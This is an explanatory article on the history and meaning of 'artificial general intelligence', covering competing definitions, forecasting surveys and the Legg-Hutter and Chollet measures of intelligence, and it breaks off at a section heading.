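# Artificial general intelligence as a stated goal around 2020, and what the term is taken to mean

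## Where the term came from and the words close to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or outperforms people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, learning and planning. Around 2020, a few large laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and many small projects said they were trying to build it, but they did not fully agree on what the term meant. This was partly because people with quite different interests had adopted it at different times.

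### An old aim and a new name

The goal of building machines with human-level intelligence is much older than the term "artificial general intelligence". The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence became a field of research, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI during its first sixty years.

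Simon's date passed without such a machine. Funding agencies had already begun in the 1970s to press for applied results, and researchers turned to problems on which they could show progress, such as chess, speech recognition and medical diagnosis. The result was narrow AI, which IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes as systems that show intelligence only within their own domains. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, spent the late 1990s designing an AI system at the company Webmind. In April 2001 he complained that the field dealt almost entirely with "highly specialized problems constituting small aspects of intelligence". Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, contrasted this work with "Real AI", by which he meant programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. His complaint is compatible with Brooks's recollection, because Brooks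 describes what attracted people to the field rather than what they worked on once they were in it.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that machines able to assemble goods atom by atom, or AI able to run a whole military economy, would set off an arms race that mutual deterrence could not stabilize. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do the work of a human mind at almost any stage of running an industry or a war. Such systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such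 as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

That definition already contains much of the later argument about AGI: it makes a comparison with humans, covers a wide range of tasks, does not require consciousness, and includes a test based on replacing human workers, which OpenAI would later make the core of its own wording. But the later movement did not get the term from Gubrud. In the blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he learned of the 1997 paper only some years after he had begun using the phrase.

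Goertzel's use of the term dates from about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers with ambitious AI projects. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not very fond of it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but that phrase implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed a poor description of a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, a thesis John Searle had named and attacked.

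Accounts differ on when the new term caught on. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007. Contributors to the book were certainly using it earlier. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the book that was put online that August, uses "AGI" throughout and gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

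A research community took longer to form. Goertzel says in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that one of his main goals in building one was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects, though he also hoped to encourage other people's. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist, organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free, and the two men, mostly Klein, covered the costs from their own limited funds. At the workshop, Goertzel realised that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and in some cases AGI projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of harming their reputations.

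He remembers the preceding decade as harsher. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people "thought you were a nutcase" if you even talked about building thinking machines. His recollection deserves some caution, because Goertzel is the movement's chief promoter and a story of early persecution suits a founder. But it fits what else is known of the period, when many AI researchers avoided the phrase "human-level" because, after two rounds of failed predictions, it made them sound like dreamers.

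The first full AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. In 2011 it met at Google's headquarters, which suggests how far the subject's standing had recovered. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which organises the series, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, an assessment of statements by the heads of two technology companies that AGI had arrived.

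Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier writers on human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to their own favoured method. He wanted to keep the goal separate from the approach, so the early conferences admitted researchers with any approach, including logicians, designers of software models of the mind, and theorists such as Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence. "AGI" therefore came to name a goal without implying a particular method. This helps explain how projects with almost nothing technical in common could all declare the same aim by 2020.

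### Neighbouring terms

Goertzel defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve varied goals in varied environments, without reference to people. Legg and Hutter put the same idea into mathematical form. The definition now in common use adds a comparison with people, whom a machine must match or outperform across most cognitive tasks. A machine can meet one definition but not the other, and several of the words people use alongside AGI, or in place of it, add to the confusion.

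*Narrow AI* is the usual opposite of AGI. A chess program or a system that reads X-rays may be excellent at its work and useless at anything else. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a program can do, not how simple or impressive it is.

*Human-level AI* is AI whose ability is comparable to a person's, however it works inside. Writers often treat it as a synonym for AGI, which is harmless as long as they mean human level at nearly everything. But a program can also reach human level at one task, such as transcribing speech, and remain narrow. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because the machine would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He expected real systems to develop through "varied and unexpected forms" and to bypass human equivalence,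 in which case there may never be a machine that is exactly human-level.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His famous argument was that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). The AGI pioneers expected machines to pass the human level in time, a level Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

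The word "superintelligence" has lately acquired a second, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies are supposed to use the new term for all AI, including narrow AI, although some have continued to write "AI". The word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), but readers of American government documents from late 2026 cannot assume that meaning.

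*Cognitive architecture* and *brain emulation* describe ways of building a system rather than how capable it is. A cognitive architecture is a model of how the parts of a mind, including memory, perception, learning and choice of action, fit together. Researchers often build one as working software. A well-known example is Soar, begun in the early 1980s by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, who later became a regular at the AGI conferences. Some people develop architectures in the hope of reaching AGI. Others want to explain how humans think, and would count it a success if a program made the same mistakes as a person.

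Brain emulation, one of several conceivable routes to AGI, would copy the structure of a biological brain into software in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. A faithful emulation of a human brain should be generally intelligent because the original is, though its makers might still not understand why it worked. Gubrud allowed for systems modelled on the brain without requiring them, and Voss explicitly preferred designing a mind from concepts to reverse-engineering one. Any count of AGI projects, including the 72 that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found in 2020, depends on whether it includes teams that work on architectures or brain models and may or may not be aiming for a general machine.

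### Generality and level

Separating generality from level of ability clears up much of the confusion among these terms. Generality is the range of things a system can do or learn to do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it is far better at arithmetic than any person and can do nothing else. By contrast, Musser describes the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, as barely articulate yet general, since a user could ask them about almost anything and get some kind of answer.

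Early AGI researchers understood that generality is a matter of degree. Voss treated it as a continuum that runs from hard-wired responses, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. His own prototype aimed at roughly animal-level ability and left language and abstract thought for later. So in 2002 someone could start an AGI project without promising anything close to a human mind at first. At the 2010 conference Goertzel presented a formal definition of how general an intelligence is, separate from how intelligent it is. He also conceded that "general" is a slightly awkward word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. On this view no machine is completely general, so it is more useful to ask how general a machine is.

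Voss also argued that making a system more general reduces its skill at any one task. If Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion, all other things being equal. That condition matters because more computing power or a better design can raise both range and skill. Still, the example shows why progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the other. Deep Blue played well enough to beat the world champion in 1997, but observers learned almost nothing from its victory about how to build a system that could also learn to drive.

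The common definition of AGI requires both generality and ability, and people who stress different ones can agree on all of a machine's test results yet disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, stresses generality. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He also observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence, or something unrelated to ability, such as consciousness. The early language models were nowhere near AGI in the sense of superintelligence.

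### Stated aims and stated purposes

People use "goal" both for what a project is trying to build and for what its members hope the result will do. A project's stated aim is what its members publicly say they are building, in this case AGI, and its stated purpose is what they publicly say it is for, such as benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge or making money.

The first AGI workshop shows how the aim of building AGI can differ from the purpose behind it. Klein's main concern in life was human immortality, and Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he won Klein over by arguing that AGI systems could solve the biological problems of life extension. Both men then aimed to build AGI, but Klein's purpose was longer life. Voss had the same aim but made a more commercial case for it, arguing that a system that learned skills for itself would spare companies the cost of programming a new one for every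 application. Gubrud did not share the aim and wrote about AGI to warn of it.

An outsider can also learn little about a laboratory's aim from its purpose. A laboratory that wants to cure diseases might try to build a general machine or a narrow tool for predicting protein shapes, and its mission statement could be the same either way.

Stated aims are easier to count than actual purposes, but they include only what people are willing to declare. The researchers Goertzel met in 2006 were aiming for AGI but kept it to themselves, so a survey of public statements that year would have missed them. Once the term began to attract investors and recruits, the more likely error was to count projects that had adopted it but were doing little to develop AGI.

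## What a definition of AGI has to fix: tasks, comparison, threshold and autonomy

Anyone who wants to check whether a project has reached AGI needs a more exact definition than "AI that matches or outperforms people across most cognitive tasks". In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition. Lee (2026) points out in the Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich grades his own predictions every year but has nothing to grade this one against.

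*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) presents a formal framework in which the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and outside tools. Most definitions in use specify only some of these.

### Which tasks count, and for how much

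The broadest definitions cover everything people do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work such as mending a pipe or removing an appendix. A definition limited to cognitive tasks leaves out the manual part of such jobs, so a system could meet it without a robot body.

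Limiting the tasks to paid work removes a lot of thinking, such as helping a child with homework, and brings physical labour back in unless the definition excludes it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used the tasks in O*NET, a database of what American workers do in each occupation, so anyone can look up whether a task counts. The 2019 definition leaves out tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a regular panel of forecasters, counts only non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations.

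A list of tasks does not settle how much each one counts. Suppose a definition gives task *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. A system gets *s*ᵢ = 1 if it beats the human comparator on that task, meaning the person or group the definition measures AI against, and *s*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. Its overall score is then

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

and the same test results can produce very different values of *S*. Equal weights treat a task that a few hundred people do the same as one that fills the working day of millions. They also depend on how finely the list happens to divide the work, because splitting "draft a contract" into five tasks makes it count five times. Weighting by hours worked favours common jobs such as driving and shop work, while weighting by wages favours surgery and management.

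*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. In his view, transformative AI will have arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

A weighted average can also hide failures. Majumdar therefore defines two scores: the average performance over all tasks, and the level a system reaches on all but a small share of them. A system that scores 100 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest has the same average, 50, as one that scores 50 on everything. But if the definition lets a system fall short on only 10% of tasks, the first system's level is 0 and the second's is 50.

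### Which people

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published definitions that compare AI with "humans" or "human performance". Fletcher and Khan observe that these terms could refer to the best person at a task, a person picked at random or an average over everyone, and that some discussions imply a comparison with many people together. An AI needs little skill to beat the median adult at drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, because that person has never done either, but beating the best lawyer or radiologist may be harder than meeting any other part of the definition.

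Majumdar goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference. People differ in ability, culture, stage of development, schooling and access to tools. Nobody has agreed on a standard mix of tasks, a way to combine a person's abilities into one figure, or the resources people should have when they take the test. He adds that people are not general in any formal sense. They do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for, and fail at things that are trivial for a machine, such as large-scale arithmetic. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

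Specifying a percentile resolves much of Majumdar's complaint. People's heights vary too, but the median height is still a definite number. The 2019 survey used the median person paid to do the task in 2019, and the Forecasting Research Institute used the 90th percentile of professional employees, based on their performance in 2025. Both definitions also need to specify a population and a year, because the median of all adults is far below the median of people who do a task for a living, and a standard that followed the current workforce would rise whenever workers got better tools. Part of the complaint still applies, because neither definition specifies which tools the worker may use, and by 2025 many professionals were already working with AI.

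His point that people are not general is a weaker objection to this kind of definition, which uses people only as the standard of comparison for each task and gets its generality from the list of tasks.

A percentile threshold compares the machine with a different person for each task. Even if the definition named only the median, a machine that passed would equal the typical accountant at accounting, the typical translator at translating, and so on through hundreds of occupations, which would put it well beyond any individual. Measuring the machine against one median adult on every task avoids this, but it sets a much lower bar for skilled work.

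### How much is "most", and on what terms

"Most" can mean 51% or nearly all. The 2019 survey specified more than 90% of tasks, and the 2016 wording required every task. The Forecasting Research Institute applies its threshold to each occupation separately. A system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one of these occupations would be enough to delay AGI. The 2019 rule pools all tasks, so machines could fail at whole occupations as long as these made up less than a tenth of the tasks.

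The 2019 definition also lets machines reach the threshold "collectively", so thousands of narrow programs could satisfy it together without any of them being general. The 2016 phrase "unaided machines" permits the same reading. Such definitions describe how much work machines can take over. To define AGI, they would also have to require that one system can do all of that work.

The word "unaided" is ambiguous. It cannot exclude all human involvement, because somebody has to give the machine its task, but a definition may or may not allow a person to break the job into steps, correct mistakes along the way or check the result. If a program's legal briefs are better than most lawyers' only after a lawyer has corrected them, the comparison measures the combined work of the program and the lawyer. Mann's test implicitly requires a good deal of autonomy, since few employers would hire an agent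 that needed constant help.

When a definition includes a cost limit, a system can come to meet it by getting cheaper, without becoming more capable. The 2016 definition requires machines to be cheaper than workers. The Forecasting Research Institute allows a running cost of up to five times that of equivalent human labour, but counts only commercially available systems. A system that outperformed professionals at three times their cost would meet the institute's cost limit, but would not meet the 2016 one until the price of computing fell far enough.

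*Clarifying and predicting AGI* sorts systems by the length of the tasks at which they beat people. A "1-minute AGI" would beat people at tasks such as looking up facts or answering questions about a short passage. A "1-hour AGI" would beat them at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a "1-day AGI" at developing new apps or negotiating business deals. A system could qualify as a 1-hour AGI but not as a 1-day AGI, for instance because it loses track of long projects.

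### An invented example

In a made-up example, a system is tested on 100 cognitive tasks, 60 of which people do for pay. It beats the median adult on 85 of the 100 and the median professional on 55. For unpaid tasks, "professional" means someone with long practice. Of the 60 paid tasks, the system beats the median professional on 33, which account for 40% of the wages. It finishes only 20 of the 60 without human help.

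| Definition of AGI | The system's result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the median adult on more than half of cognitive tasks | 85% | Yes |
| Beats the median adult on more than 90% of cognitive tasks | 85% | No |
| Beats the median professional on more than half of cognitive tasks | 55% | Yes |
| Beats the median professional on more than half of paid tasks, counted equally | 33 of 60, or 55% | Yes |
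| Beats the median professional on more than half of paid tasks, weighted by wages | 40% | No |
| Beats the median professional, unaided, on more than half of paid tasks | At most 20 of 60, or 33% | No |

Weighting the tasks by wages changes the answer from yes to no, because the tasks on which professionals still beat the system account for more of the wages. Those 27 paid tasks carry an average of 2.2% of the wages each, compared with 1.2% for the 33 on which the system wins. The system also had help with at least 13 of those 33.

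Published definitions divide in the same way. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The system meets that definition with either comparator, if "most" means more than half. It fails the 2019 survey's definition even before physical tasks are counted, because 55% is far below 90%. It also fails the Forecasting Research Institute's, since a system cannot beat the 90th percentile on more tasks than it beats the median. At 40%, it misses Mann's threshold of half of all jobs, measured by money, if jobs follow the same pattern as tasks. OpenAI's definition combines paid work with autonomy, and the system fails it whether one counts tasks or wages.

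### How wording changes forecasts

These choices also affect what experts predict. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, using a definition almost unchanged from 2016, and 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

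Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded advantages that come only from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116.

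The two dates are inconsistent if taken literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

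Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go, which may have brought difficulties to mind. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or that they may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

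Physical work can only be part of the explanation, because respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house by about 2040. Confusion between capability and adoption looks more plausible, since readers of the results have also mixed them up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question expressly excluded. Language models drafted most of that report, though RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

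Even with the same definition, forecasts varied with the format of the question. Some respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. Others were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to produce the headline date of 2047.

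The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In her *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace mentions a further survey, run in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

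In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would agree, assuming they did so by then. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave the same probability and the year 2047. The institute's article is also inconsistent about the comparator. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the forecast as the year a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance", which is a much higher standard.

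Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has two AGI questions that both date from 2020 and have different resolution criteria, the conditions that settle a question. The weaker one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that January and requires four things of a single system:

- passing a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
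- scoring at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- reaching the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learning to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) followed in August with stricter requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which, according to Manifold's copy of the question, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must also average at least 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from instructions.

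The human comparators also differ. The weaker question uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, although one of them is a 75th-percentile SAT score, which three-quarters of students don't reach. The stronger question requires only that "at least some humans" could complete each task. Both require a single unified system, a condition missing from the 2016 and 2019 survey definitions. The stronger question, as Matuschak copied it into his notes, rules out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for the separate tests.

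In October 2025 the forecasters' estimates were August 2027 for the weaker question and October 2033 for the stronger. By February 2026 the stronger estimate had moved to April 2033, according to the Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the page. The gap of about six years is much easier to justify than the 69 years in Grace's survey, since the stronger question requires more, above all the robot. Both dates depend on somebody testing a system and announcing the result, so a laboratory could have a qualifying system for some time before either question resolved.

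Definitions do not explain every difference between forecasts. The stronger Metaculus question includes a robot and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, yet the institute's experts gave a date about 17 years later. That may be partly because excelling in every office occupation is harder than passing four tests. But different people answered the two questions, and Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition.

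## Definitions based on learning and adaptation

The survey definitions, Mann's test and the Metaculus questions all specify the tasks in advance and measure how well a machine performs them. Rival definitions are based on how well a system copes with tasks that are new to it, which is closer to how Goertzel defines general intelligence. The best known are Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical measure, François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficient learning, and Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as coping with too little knowledge and time.

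### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' and AI researchers' existing definitions of intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula.

In their framework an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how two coins will land. Nobody tells the agent what its goal is. It has to work out from the rewards what pays, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The agent's score is

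Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

where:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is a single environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1;
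- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity;
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program;
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This definition has the same form as a weighted score over a list of jobs, but it covers every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. It does not compare performance with that of humans.

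The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. An agent that assumes simple patterns will do well on average when simple environments carry most of the weight.

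As one would hope, the measure ranks Deep Blue very low, because it earns high rewards at chess and almost nothing elsewhere, and ranks a crude learning program higher. That program only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, but it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. Human brains are specialised for human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. A machine could therefore outscore people on this measure and still be unable to do most of their jobs.

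### A toy case and the choice of machine

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.275. Agent B scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.256. A scores higher because it is perfect in the simplest environment, even though B collects almost twice as much total reward.

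The full measure also gives more weight to simple environments, as Legg and Hutter intended. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Running a hospital or arguing a lawsuit presumably involves a very complex environment, so the score contains little information about the abilities that most AGI definitions describe.

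A second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a task that takes one command in one programming language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter measure *K* on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose a different reference machine needs 3 bits for environment 1, 2 bits for environment 2 and still 5 for environment 3. The first two weights swap. A now scores 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.175, and B scores 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.294, so B now counts as more intelligent although neither agent has changed.

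A well-known theorem limits how much *K* can vary between machines. Any such machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to every *K*. This limit is helpful for rough estimates of large complexities, but less so when the complexities are exponents, because a change of one bit doubles or halves a weight and a translation program may be thousands of bits long.

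In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take an AIXI built on one machine and define an environment that gives no reward forever after that AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, the AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes. They conclude that the score is subjective.

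Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between two of these would matter little for highly capable agents. Legg and Joel Veness tried this out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They sampled programs at random from one simple machine, used them as environments, and found that the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is some evidence that a sensible choice of machine gives sensible scores, but they tried only one machine and close variants of it, and judged the scores against what they already believed about the agents.

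*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that in the related problem of predicting a sequence, the choice of reference machine matters only while the sequence is short, because enough data will override any initial bias. This argument is much weaker for agents, because their own actions determine what data they get. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI whose reference machine assigns a very high probability to losing all reward forever if it departs from some routine. As long as the routine yields tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

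Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural one. Requiring short translation programs to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Without a criterion for naturalness, their objection rules out an absolute scale of intelligence. It matters less for a practical test, because the designers can state which machine they use, as the 2019 survey listed its tasks.

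No one can calculate the score exactly either, because *K* is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever without giving an answer, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, and statisticians use a finite set of checks. For a working test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter propose sampling environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time.

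### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone. He argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His extreme example is a table that pairs past situations with suitable responses. Given a new situation, the system uses the response stored for the most similar old one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle situations unlike those in the table.

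He saw the same pattern in game-playing systems. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game *Dota 2*, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Great skill at a game is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to use general abilities to learn it, but a machine can reach the same level by methods that are useless for anything else.

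Legg and Hutter say they would count a gigantic look-up table as intelligent if it really did perform well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. But Chollet would look for the intelligence in whoever or whatever had filled in the table.

His own definition is that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out some detail, his formula is

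intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

*Value* is how much we care about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. The other terms are shares of the shortest program that would perform the task well enough, which can be called the solution:

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
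- *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training. If one system learns all it needs in 10 steps and another takes 100, Chollet counts only 10 steps for the first, even if both sit through all 100.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have handled the training perfectly. It is zero if simply repeating what worked in training is enough.

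In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4 for both. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The other has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The second system learned from less data, but it counts as less intelligent under the formula because it started with much higher priors.

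Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past. This is in some tension with Legg and Hutter's emphasis on simplicity, although their measure also rewards agents that keep learning when a simple guess fails.

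Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so it too is impossible to compute exactly and can still depend on the choice of machine. But the machine no longer determines how much each task counts, because Chollet leaves that to an openly subjective judgement of value. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a specified range of tasks, and recommends the range of human experience. Like Majumdar, he regards people as specialists. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore rejects AGI as a goal if it means absolute generality, but accepts it if it means generality comparable to a person's.

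### The original ARC puzzles

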